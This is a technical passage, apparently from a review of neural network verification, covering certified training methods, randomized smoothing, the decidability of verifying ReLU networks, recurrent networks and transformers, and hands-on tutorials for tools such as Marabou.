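| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose training minimises only the interval bound. The bound's slope in s is 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step lowers s by 0.2, and five steps bring s to 0. The network then computes 2·ReLU(x1), and interval analysis is exact. It can now prove both y ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2.5, but only because the output no longer depends on x2.

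Adversarial training would not change s. The worst output is 2 for every s, so the gradient is zero, and the network keeps a true property that we cannot prove with intervals. The clipped network from the earlier section gets exact bounds and still uses x2, but it needs an extra neuron, and training only adjusts existing weights.

Practical methods limit the damage by mixing the two aims. They minimise κ times the ordinary loss plus (1 − κ) times the upper bound, with κ between 0 and 1. Say the data contain one example, the input (0, 1) with correct output 1. The network outputs s there, so the squared error is (1 − s)², and the mixed loss is

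κ(1 − s)² + (1 − κ)(2 + 2s)

Every setting of κ sacrifices some of one aim for the other. For κ between 1/2 and 1, the minimum is at s = 2 − 1/κ. Setting κ = 0.8 gives s = 0.75, an output of 0.75 and a bound of 3.5, which proves neither property. Setting κ = 2/3 gives s = 0.5, which proves y ≤ 3 but produces only half the correct output.

Mao measures the effect with a quantity called tightness, the width of the true output range divided by the width of the interval range. For the example network it is 1/(1 + s), so it rises from 0.5 to 1 as s falls from 1 to 0. Mao explains this by the signs of the weights. In a network of two linear layers, interval analysis is exact if, for every input and output, all paths between them have weight products of the same sign. The two paths from x2 to y have products s and −s, which cancel in the network's true output, but interval analysis adds their absolute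 values. Interval training therefore discourages cancellation, which some functions require. Mao's example is the linear map with rows (1, 2) and (−3, 4), which no network of two linear layers can compute with exact interval bounds.

Mao also proves that in a linear network with random initial weights, tightness shrinks exponentially with depth. The interval bounds of an untrained deep network are therefore too loose for the loss to guide training usefully. The usual remedy is to start with a tiny ε and increase it gradually, which took hundreds of passes through the data in the original method. Later work shortened this process by using better initial weights.

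### Softening the interval loss with attacks

Newer methods reduce the pressure on the weights by combining intervals with attacks. SABR finds an attack point and computes intervals only for a small box around it. In the example network an attack might return (1, 0). If the small box is τ times as wide as the full square and stays inside it, then x1 lies in [1 − 2τ, 1] and x2 in [−τ, τ], and the bound becomes 2 + 2τs. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the attack loss, here

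α(2 + 2s) + (1 − α)·2 = 2 + 2αs

When τ and α are both 0.1, the two methods produce the same loss on this network, and the pull on s is a tenth of what it was.

In general, neither loss remains a valid upper bound on the worst case. Singh and colleagues point out that this is harmless, because soundness matters only when a verifier checks the trained network.

Two other methods in the monograph, COLT and TAPS, work inside the network. COLT looks for what Singh and colleagues call latent adversarial examples, which are points in the verifier's shape at some layer that lead to a wrong output but that no permitted input produces. With s = 1 and the property y ≤ 3, the point h1 = h2 = 2 is an example. COLT trains the later layers to handle such points, then freezes a layer and moves on to the next. TAPS runs intervals through the first part of the network and an attack through the rest, so that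 the intervals' overestimate and the attack's underestimate partly cancel.

### What certified training achieves

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change to the image makes the network mislabel it. The table combines results from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, and Tiny ImageNet, another set of small photographs, has 200.

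| Training method | CIFAR-10, change up to 2/255 | CIFAR-10, change up to 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, change up to 1/255 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 88.7 / about 0 | 73.6 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 | Melis and colleagues |
| Intervals only | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| SABR | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 | Kaulen and colleagues |
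| MTL-IBP | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 | Kaulen and colleagues |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 | Melis and colleagues |

For the zeros in the first row, Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten images for each network, and the verifier proved none of them robust within 1,000 seconds each. Yet a strong attack failed on 72 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, so that network is probably robust on most of them, even though a verifier can't prove it. AD-CERT, the method Melis and colleagues propose, uses such a network as a teacher. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's scores on attacked images, while an interval loss keeps the student's bounds tight.

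At the larger change of 8/255, five years of work have brought little improvement. Intervals alone certified 34.97 per cent in a 2021 paper that Kaulen and colleagues cite, and AD-CERT certifies 35.84 per cent. SortNet, a different design with special layers that limit how fast the output can change, reaches 40.39 per cent. But it certifies only 56.9 per cent at 2/255, well below SABR, MTL-IBP and AD-CERT, and 18.2 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, less than intervals alone.

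Some of the apparent progress elsewhere came from careless comparison. *CTBENCH* (2024) retrained the older methods with well-chosen settings and found that the advantage of the newer ones dropped significantly. Kaulen and colleagues add that one pair of standard and certified accuracy figures is weak evidence about a method, since changing its settings can raise one and lower the other. They therefore compare whole trade-off curves. At the smaller input changes, SABR does best on standard accuracy and MTL-IBP on certified accuracy.

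Kaulen and colleagues also chose the settings on the same test images that they used for the final score, a common but bad practice in the field. When they chose them on held-out training images instead, the curves for 2/255 were worse throughout. The table therefore makes their networks look somewhat better than they are.

### Why looser bounds can train better

Training with intervals, the loosest of the common domains, often gives higher certified accuracy than training with zonotopes or CROWN, even though tighter verifiers raise fewer false alarms. Part of the reason is that tighter domains need more computation, and training calls the verifier at every step. But Singh and colleagues note that tighter domains bring no better trade-off even on small networks, where the extra computation is manageable.

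*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and Balunović, 2021) traces the problem to two properties of the bounds, continuity and sensitivity. Gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights having small effects on the loss, and the slope rule in CROWN breaks this. For a single neuron h = ReLU(x + b), with x in [−1, 1] and a trainable bias b, the rule picks slope 1 for the lower line if b is slightly above 0, which makes the lower bound on h about −1. If b is slightly below 0, the rule picks slope 0, and the bound is 0. A tiny change in b can therefore move the bound by about 1, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. The interval bound is 0 on both sides.

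Sensitivity is how strongly and irregularly the loss changes when the weights change. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) treats high sensitivity as a sign of many local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck. Jovanović and Balunović tried to fix the tighter relaxations and found that improving one property often made another worse. The 2024 paper proposes smoothing the loss itself with Gaussian noise, which turns jumps in the loss into slopes.

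Mao's measurements suggest a further cause. Interval training directly raises tightness, which makes the finished network easy for any verifier to handle. Methods with an interval component had 17 to 80 times the tightness of plain adversarial training, while COLT, which has no interval component, had 8 times.

The paradox doesn't always hold. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the last step. Carefully tuned by Kaulen and colleagues, it certifies 60.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and reaches 76.3 per cent standard accuracy, both higher than with pure intervals. At 8/255 the extra precision doesn't improve certified accuracy.

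### Majority vote under random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier f, including one far too large for a verifier. It builds a new classifier g that adds random noise to the input and returns the answer f gives most often:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + δ) = c )

Here δ is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for every pixel with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability of the winning class. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restate the central theorem, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. If p is above 1/2, then g gives the same answer for every input within Euclidean distance

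R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16.

A flat decision boundary shows where the formula comes from. If x lies at distance r from the boundary, the noise carries it across with probability 1 − Φ(r/σ), so p = Φ(r/σ) and the formula returns exactly r. For boundaries of other shapes, the proof shows that Φ⁻¹(p) can fall by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. In the worked case, Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 2.33 and falls by at most 2 per unit, so it stays positive, and p stays above 1/2, up to a distance of 1.16.

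This distance combines the changes to all pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each by ε moves the image by √3072·ε, or about 55ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.16 covers every change of up to about 5/255 per pixel. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than 1/255 per pixel. The certified accuracies in the previous table are for per-pixel changes, so they aren't directly comparable with results for smoothing.

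The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may still change its answer when x changes slightly. Albarghouthi's single paragraph on the subject describes the network as robust "with a high probability", and a beginner could easily think this refers to f.

The probability enters because nobody can compute p exactly. The certifier runs f on N noisy copies and derives a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 1 − α. If all N copies get the same answer, this bound is α^(1/N), because with a smaller p such a unanimous vote would have had a probability below α. For α = 0.001:

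| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 688 | 0.990 | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The radius of 1.16 in the worked example takes at least 688 runs of the network, and more if some copies disagree. At this α, unlucky sampling can make a certificate wrong in up to one case in a thousand. Each prediction also takes extra runs. Sun and colleagues use 100 noisy copies, while a network from certified training runs once.

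The table also shows that even a perfect vote certifies only a limited radius, which rises from 0.75 to 1.91 with a thousand times as many copies. Measured results show the same limit. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), plain smoothing with σ = 0.25 certifies 69 per cent of handwritten digits at radius 0.75 and none at radius 1. With σ = 0.5 it certifies 70.6 per cent at radius 1, 23.8 per cent at 1.5 and none at 1.75.

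More noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to recognise. Developers therefore train f on noisy images or put a denoiser in front of it. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, work very well as denoisers. Even so, Sun and colleagues explain that no single σ does well at both small and large radii, and that the best value varies from image to image.

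Picking the best σ for each image would break the theorem, which compares x with its neighbours under the same noise. Sun and colleagues prove that σ may vary as long as it stays constant within the certified ball. They use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ, so that choice has its own certified radius. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the two error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, the method achieves a relative improvement of 15.6 to 20 per cent over earlier methods with variable noise at radii from 0.5 to 1, but it adds about 60 per cent to the computation.

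### What else the 2025 monograph teaches

Albarghouthi's notation can state properties that compare several runs of a network, but the book never shows how to verify one efficiently. Singh and colleagues' monograph does this with the DiffPoly domain, which also bounds the difference between the two copies of each neuron. Suppose we want to prove that the example network's output never falls when x1 rises and x2 stays fixed. Intervals for two separate runs put both outputs in [0, 4], which only shows that their difference is between −4 and 4. With DiffPoly, we can use the fact that z1 and z2 both rise with x1. Since a ReLU never decreases, y cannot fall.

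The same idea works against an attacker who must use one fixed alteration for many images, which Singh and colleagues consider more realistic than a different one for each image. Training against this weaker attacker loses less accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the CITRUS method reaches 63.1 per cent standard accuracy and 39.9 per cent certified average accuracy.

Another section of the chapter covers the reuse of proofs. A developer may need to check 10,000 to 100,000 properties on one network, and to recheck them after every repair. Proof sharing stores a template, a set of values at an inner layer from which the remaining layers provably reach only acceptable outputs. In the example network, the box with h1 and h2 both in [0, 1.25] is a template for y ≤ 2.5. Any set of inputs whose bounds fall inside this box needs no further work. The method saves time only if the check is fast and often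 succeeds. In the experiments that Singh and colleagues report, proof sharing made zonotope analysis up to three times as fast. Adapting the templates to compressed versions of a network gave speedups of up to four times.

The monograph also covers probabilities over the inputs, which are different from the sampling error in smoothing. In the example network, about 14 per cent of the input square violates y ≤ 1.5, so the property holds for a random input with probability about 0.86. A verifier can bound this probability by cutting the square into pieces and adding up the areas of those where the proof succeeds. A later chapter applies intervals and zonotopes to a program's derivatives. If they prove that a derivative is never negative, the output never falls as that input increases.

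The chapter on interpretation explains how to find what a proof depends on. The ProFIt method takes the bounds on each neuron in the second-to-last layer and repeatedly discards the less important half for as long as the proof still holds. It then maps the remaining neurons back to the pixels that influence them. Singh and colleagues report that the proofs for ordinary networks relied on pixels with no meaning for a human viewer. Adversarial training removed some of these pixels from the proofs. Networks trained with CROWN-IBP relied on no meaningless pixels but also missed some meaningful ones, much as the example network became provable by dropping x2. COLT, which combines attacks with bounds, kept the meaningful pixels and filtered out meaningless ones.

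## Bollig's lecture notes on what can be decided

In his lecture notes of April 2026, Bollig considers which verification problems an algorithm can solve, however long it runs. A problem is decidable if some algorithm stops with the correct answer on every instance. If no such algorithm exists, the problem is undecidable, and no verifier for it can be both sound and complete.

Verification is decidable for feed-forward ReLU networks but undecidable in general for recurrent networks and transformers, which read inputs of any length.

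### A logic for properties of networks

Bollig's specification language starts from linear real arithmetic, the logic into which Albarghouthi's book translates networks. Formulas may also use "for all x" and "there is an x", and they may contain the statement N(x1, …, xm) = (y1, …, yn), which means that the network N maps these inputs to these outputs. For the example network, the claim y ≤ 2.5 becomes

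for all x1, x2, y: ( N(x1, x2) = y and −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 ) ⇒ y ≤ 2.5

The language can also express properties that Albarghouthi's preconditions and postconditions cannot. One of them is that every number occurs as an output:

for all y there are x1, x2 with N(x1, x2) = y

This is false for the example network, whose output is never negative. It becomes true if y ranges only over non-negative numbers, because the input (y/2, 0) gives the output y.

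Robustness around a set R of images takes more work. If the changes to all pixels may add up to at most ε, the formula is

for all x, x′, y, y′: ( N(x) = y and N(x′) = y′ and x is in R and |x1 − x1′| + … + |xm − xm′| ≤ ε ) ⇒ y and y′ have the same top-scoring labels

The language has no absolute values, so Bollig adds a variable for each pixel that equals x′ − x if x ≤ x′ and x − x′ otherwise. For the labels, the notes list every possible set of top scorers, which gives 1,023 cases for ten labels. A shorter formula states, for each label, that it is a top scorer in y if and only if it is a top scorer in y′.

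### Real numbers as infinite words

To decide whether such a formula is true, the proof first replaces each statement about a network with arithmetic, much as Albarghouthi's encoding does. Bollig then decides the resulting formula about real numbers with a technique that goes back to the logician Julius Richard Büchi.

The proof represents a real number as an infinite word consisting of a sign, binary digits, a point and infinitely many further digits. The number 6.5 becomes +110•1000…, or equally +110•0111…, just as 0.999… equals 1 in decimals. Several numbers occupy parallel tracks with their points aligned, and a Büchi automaton reads them one column at a time. This is a machine with finitely many states that accepts an infinite word if it can pass through a final state infinitely often.

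The automaton needs little memory to check addition. It reads the columns from left to right, so it reads each column before it knows the carry from the right, and it remembers whether the next column has to produce one. To check 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0 in binary, it first reads the digits 0, 0 and 1 before the point, which are correct only if a carry arrives. The next column, 1, 1 and 0, produces that carry, and the remaining digits are all zeros.

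The other operations follow from addition. Doubling x means adding x to a copy of itself, and x = (2/3)·y holds if 3x = 2y. The logical words correspond to operations on automata:

- "or" combines two automata into one that accepts whatever either accepts,
- "not" swaps the accepted and rejected words,
- "there is an x" erases the track for x.

"For all x, P holds" means the same as "there is no x for which P is false". Once the construction has erased every track, the formula is true if the remaining automaton accepts at least one input. An algorithm can check this in time proportional to the automaton's size.

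The example network needs seven tracks. For the claim y ≤ 1.5, the automaton accepts the words that spell out a run of the network with inputs in the square and an output above 1.5. One of them encodes the input (1, 0):

| Track | Sign | Twos | Ones | After the point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | + | 0 | 1 | 000… |
| x2 | + | 0 | 0 | 000… |
| z1, z2, h1, h2 (the same on each track) | + | 0 | 1 | 000… |
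| y | + | 1 | 0 | 000… |

The claim is therefore false. For y ≤ 2.5 the corresponding automaton accepts nothing, which proves the claim.

This proves that an algorithm exists, but it does not provide a fast verifier. Erasing a track and then applying "not" can make an automaton exponentially larger, and the best general bound that Bollig cites for formulas of this kind is doubly exponential. But the method is easy to extend. One exercise adds the condition "x is a power of two", for which the automaton essentially needs to check that the word has a single 1, somewhere before the point.

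### What "efficiently solvable" means

Bollig calls one fragment of the language efficiently solvable. Its formulas can use "there is" but not "for all", and "not" can appear only directly in front of a basic statement. Deciding whether such a formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, so the fragment is efficient only compared with the full language. The notes give a polynomial-time method only for reachability questions about networks whose activations are all the identity. These questions reduce to a linear program.

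Most useful properties are negations of formulas in the fragment, including robustness, fairness (for example, a loan decision must not depend on gender) and the equivalence of two networks. A single counterexample refutes each of them. But to refute the property that every number occurs as an output, one has to name a number and show that no input produces it.

Smooth activation functions lead to an open problem. Bollig presents a 2023 result by Isac and three colleagues about networks that may use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, ln(1 + max(0, z)). Because a formula can also run a network backwards, from output to input, it can define the logarithm of any r between 0 and 1:

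ln r = sigmoid⁻¹(r) − 2·tanh⁻¹(r) + ln(1 + r)

Exponentials can be defined from logarithms, and multiplication from both, since x·y = e^(ln x + ln y) for positive numbers. Verifying such networks is therefore as hard as deciding arithmetic with exponentials. The logician Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm for this exists, and Bollig writes that the answer is unknown.

### Recurrent networks and a puzzle about strings

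A recurrent network updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each symbol it reads. A spam filter of this kind accepts a text as spam if its final output is at least 1/2. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether it accepts any text at all. As a result, most other verification questions about recurrent networks are also undecidable.

The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Each letter of an alphabet comes with two binary strings, and the task is to find a word for which joining the first strings gives the same result as joining the second strings. For example, if a comes with 10 and 101, and b with 11 and 1, then ab is a solution because 10·11 and 101·1 are both 1011. A program that tries longer and longer words will eventually find a solution if there is one. If there is none, the program runs forever, and no algorithm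 recognises every such case.

The next step turns strings into numbers using a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between its states at random. The building block has two states, A and B, and starts in A. If it is in B and reads 0, it moves to A with probability 1/2. If it is in A and reads 1, it moves to B with probability 1/2. Otherwise it stays put. Let p be the probability of being in B. Reading 0 changes p to p/2, and reading 1 changes it to 1/2 + p/2. For the string 011, p starts at 0 and becomes 0, 0.5 and then 0.75. In binary, 0.75 is 0.110, and the digits after the point are the string reversed.

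Different strings can give the same number. For example, 1 and 01 both give 0.5. Bollig therefore requires every string in the puzzle to start with 1. Replacing every 0 with 10 and every 1 with 11 always achieves this.

Let v1 and v2 be the numbers for a word's two strings. Automata can be combined so that the result accepts the word with probability

½·v1 + ½·(1 − v2)

The acceptance probability equals 1/2 if and only if v1 = v2, which means that the word solves the puzzle. For ab, both numbers are 0.8125 and the probability is 0.5. For ba, the strings are 1110 and 1101, the numbers are 0.4375 and 0.6875, and the probability is 0.375. An algorithm that could tell whether any word reaches exactly 1/2 would therefore solve Post's problem. To replace "exactly 1/2" with "at least" some threshold, Bollig builds an automaton with acceptance probability q(1 − q), where q is the old probability.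 This product is at least 1/4 only when q = 1/2.

Finally, a recurrent network imitates the automaton. It has one neuron for each pair of a state and the last symbol read, and each neuron stores a probability. For the building block, the neuron for state B after a 1 computes

B1 = ReLU( ½·(A0 + A1) + B0 + B1 + s − 1 )

where s is 1 if the current symbol is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the symbol is 0, the −1 makes the sum zero or negative and the ReLU returns 0. The network reads 011 as follows:

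| Read so far | A0 | B0 | A1 | B1 | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The notes state that the imitation works for every hidden state with entries between 0 and 1, but the entries must also sum to 1. If B0 and B1 were both 1, for instance, the −1 would not be enough to switch the neuron off. The entries always sum to 1 in this construction, so the proof is still correct.

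The construction depends on exact arithmetic, because each symbol read adds a binary digit to the stored numbers. A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network with D numbers of k bits each is then a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. The four neurons above, at 32 bits each, have 2^128 possible states. That is too many to list but still finite, so the question becomes decidable. Bollig sets a related exercise in which the hidden neurons can output only 0 or 1.

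Similar results hold for state space models, a newer family of sequence models. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for them in general but decidable under two restrictions that come from practice.

### An attention head that finds the maximum

A transformer processes all positions of a sequence in parallel and passes information between them through attention heads. A head uses three matrices to turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. For each position, the head scores that position's query against every position's key, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values.

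In an exercise with a printed solution, Bollig builds an attention head that computes the largest number in a sequence. Each number z enters as the vector (z, 0, 1). The query matrix picks out the third entry, which is always 1, and the key and value matrices pick out z, so each position's score is 1·z = z. Bollig uses average-hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. For the sequence 3, 7, 4, 7, the weights are 0, ½, 0 and ½, and the output is 7. Practical transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight, so the same head would return about 6.89.

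Two such layers can test whether a sequence is sorted. In the first layer, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so its head returns the largest number so far. A small feed-forward network then outputs 0 if this equals the position's own number and 1 if it doesn't. For 3, 7, 4, 7, the running maximum is 3, 7, 7, 7 and the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 0. The second layer takes the maximum of these outputs, which is 1, so the sequence is not sorted. This works for sequences of any length.

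The chapter does not go as far as verifying transformers. Bollig remarks that few works address this problem, that the general architecture is Turing-complete, and that future research needs to find classes of transformers with decidable properties. The notes also leave open what form a useful specification would take.

A model is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory can. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the transformer in the fundamental proof, by Pérez and colleagues in 2021, outputs one token for each step of the machine it simulates, so it needs an unlimited number of output tokens. Each token records the machine's state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. The known proofs also relied on hard attention. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*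 (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to softmax, using relative position information to cover arbitrary languages.

A transformer encoder, which reads its input once and gives a single answer, is much weaker. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) concludes that such encoders can count but probably cannot evaluate a logical formula with nested brackets. One might expect them to be easier to verify.

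### Inputs of any length and inputs of bounded length

Whether a transformer encoder accepts any input at all is also undecidable. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) prove this in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* with a puzzle about tiles whose edges must match. The input text lists the tiles of a proposed solution row by row, and the transformer checks that neighbouring tiles fit, which even a weak model can do. The model accepts some text if and only if the puzzle has a solution of some size, and no algorithm can decide that for every puzzle.

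Their proof uses hard attention, and they left open whether softmax would change the answer. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) show in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it does not. Two softmax layers are enough, even with no information about the order of the letters. Such a transformer can check whether the letter counts in a text satisfy a polynomial equation, for example x² = 2y² + 1, where x is the number of a's and y is the number of b's. The text aaabb satisfies this equation, since 9 = 8 + 1.

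The squares come from averaging twice. A head that gives all positions equal weight returns the share of a's in the text, here 3/5 (leaving aside the end marker). A ReLU network keeps this number at the positions that hold an a and sets it to 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives (3 × 3/5)/5 = 9/25, which is x² divided by the square of the length. Whether the transformer accepts at least one text then depends on whether the equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich, in answering Hilbert's tenth problem, proved that no algorithm can decide this for all polynomial equations.

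These proofs allow texts of any length and numbers whose precision grows with the text. Restricting either one makes the problem decidable:

| Length of the text | Precision of the numbers | Does the transformer accept any text? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | exact, or growing slowly with the length | undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange; Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| unlimited | fixed number of bits | decidable, with at least exponential worst-case cost in the cases with known lower bounds | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange; Bergsträßer and colleagues |
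| at most n tokens | any the computer can handle | decidable, and NP-complete if one measures the cost against n | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |

When text length is limited, decidability is obvious because an algorithm can try every text. With fixed precision and no length limit, the proof relies on the fact that a transformer that stores finitely many different values can distinguish only finitely many situations, so a very long text must contain parts that one can cut out without changing the answer. For transformers whose position signals repeat at regular intervals, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that if the model accepts any text, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the model's size, so an algorithm only has to search up to that length.

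For another type of transformer, that search may have to go much further. Bergsträßer and colleagues study unique-hard attention, where each position copies from a single other position, such as the nearest earlier one that matches. A small transformer of this type can check that a text counts correctly in binary. If it accepts only texts that run through every value of a 20-bit counter, with two further symbols after each value, the shortest accepted text has about 23 million symbols. By stacking such counters, they obtain transformers whose size is polynomial in n and whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. Deciding whether a transformer with unique-hard attention accepts any text, or whether two of them accept the same texts, is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

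A deployed language model matches the bounded case. It has a maximum context length and stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, so the undecidability proofs do not apply to a single call. However, decidability alone is of little help, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4699 texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to try. The bounded problem is also NP-complete, like the one for feed-forward ReLU networks.

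The unlimited case becomes relevant again when a program calls a model repeatedly and lets it read and write files. A Turing machine is a finite control unit with an unlimited tape, and the model can act as the control unit and the files as the tape. Real disks are finite, but a verifier covering every run of such a system could not rely on the context limit.

These results qualify Bollig's conclusion. The notes, which appeared in 2026 but go back to lectures from 2023–24, describe general positive decidability results for transformers as still to be explored. The two decidable cases in the table were already in print by then. Turing-completeness is also not the only obstacle, since the proofs for encoders don't rely on it.

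### When testing short texts would amount to a proof

A finite number of tests could prove that two transformers agree on all texts if a formula gave the length up to which texts must be tested. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language that models what softmax transformers can learn to do on texts longer than their training examples, to study whether such a formula exists. It proves that none exists for C-RASP in general, because the required length grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

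For the part of C-RASP that corresponds to transformers with fixed precision, the same work does give a formula for the required length, which is exponential. Testing every text of that length is infeasible for all but the smallest programs. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reduces the burden by using texts that repeat the same blocks many times and so have short descriptions. These descriptions need only polynomial length, but the number of examples needed is exponential in the size of the smallest program that does the task.

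## Tutorials that teach through working tools

Bollig's notes cover which verification problems an algorithm can solve. In five other texts, students run such an algorithm and read its output. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) prints Julia code for 18 methods beside the mathematics. Isac's July 2026 slides teach the verifier Marabou. TorchLean, the Lean framework of George and colleagues, includes small verification examples. *Tutorial* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) outlines a half-day session on networks that control physical systems. Vehicle's tutorial teaches a language for writing specifications.

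| Tutorial | The student installs | and writes | and sees | Main idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | a Julia package | a network, an input set and an output set | holds, violated or unknown | completeness costs time |
| Isac | a Python package, or Marabou from source | a property file, or constraints in Python | SAT with an input, or UNSAT | a network is a list of constraints |
| TorchLean | Lean and the TorchLean project | a model and a box of inputs | output bounds, and whether they prove the property | an outside tool's bound needs checking |
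| Tran and colleagues | nothing, if the demonstrations run in a browser | a controlled system and its specification | plots of reachable states, and a proof or counterexample | a controller's output affects its next input |
| Vehicle | Vehicle and Marabou | a specification in everyday units | a verdict, with any counterexample in the same units | specifications need a proper language |

### Eighteen solvers and the word "violated"

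In Liu and colleagues' package, NeuralVerification, a student describes a problem, picks a solver and calls `solve`. The documentation begins with MaxSens, which divides the input set into cells and bounds the output on each cell with interval arithmetic.

The documentation sets the cell width to 0.3. On the example network, this divides each input's range into seven pieces and the input square into 49 cells. The upper bound on y is 2 + 2/7, or about 2.29, which proves y ≤ 2.5. With a single cell the bound is 4, and MaxSens returns `:violated` even though the property holds.

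The survey warns that a "violated" result refutes a property only if it includes a counterexample or the solver is complete. For example, in the survey's test on an aircraft network, MaxSens returned "violated" after 0.44 seconds, but Reluplex proved the property after 2,911 seconds.

The code favours readability over speed, so its running times are a poor measure of how fast the original tools are. The package's versions of Reluplex, Planet and ReluVal finished none of 150 robustness problems with handwritten digits within 2,500 seconds per problem. Its comparison of bounding methods is more informative. On a digit classifier with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, interval arithmetic took 97 microseconds, zonotopes 8.7 milliseconds and linear programming 30 seconds. Linear programming gave the tightest bounds and interval arithmetic gave the loosest.

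One of the survey's code listings, which interprets the results of two solvers, contains a serious error. The survey correctly says that a property holds if the computed range lies inside the allowed range, but the code checks whether the allowed range lies inside the computed range. For the false claim that the example network's output always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the computed range is about [0, 2], so the code would return "holds".

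### The example network as a query

Marabou reads a network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format, and a property from a file in VNN-LIB, the format of the yearly competition. For the example network and y ≤ 2.5, the property file is:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
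(assert (>= Y_0 2.5))
```

The student then runs `./Marabou example.onnx property.vnnlib`. The last line of the property file negates the property, so the answer UNSAT (no input violates the property) proves y ≤ 2.5. If 1.5 replaces 2.5 in that line, the answer is SAT, with a counterexample such as (1, 0), where the output is 2. A run that hits a time limit gives no verdict.

Students can also build the query in Python without a network file. They declare seven variables, set their bounds, add the three equations for z1, z2 and y, and register two ReLU pairs. This illustrates the main idea of Albarghouthi's Part II, since the solver receives only constraints.

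The search works much as in Reluplex, and Isac draws it as a loop of solving, checking the ReLUs and splitting. The demonstrations then vary the command-line options, such as the rule for choosing the next ReLU. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), Marabou runs on an ordinary processor and needs no licence, so a whole class can take part.

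### Certificates for "no counterexample"

A user can check a SAT answer by running the network on the input the verifier returns, but an UNSAT answer comes with no input to run, and it could be wrong if a bug made the verifier skip a case. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible, because it is a large library that runs on several platforms. Instead, the verifier can record its reasoning in a certificate that a much smaller program checks, so that only the smaller program has to be correct.

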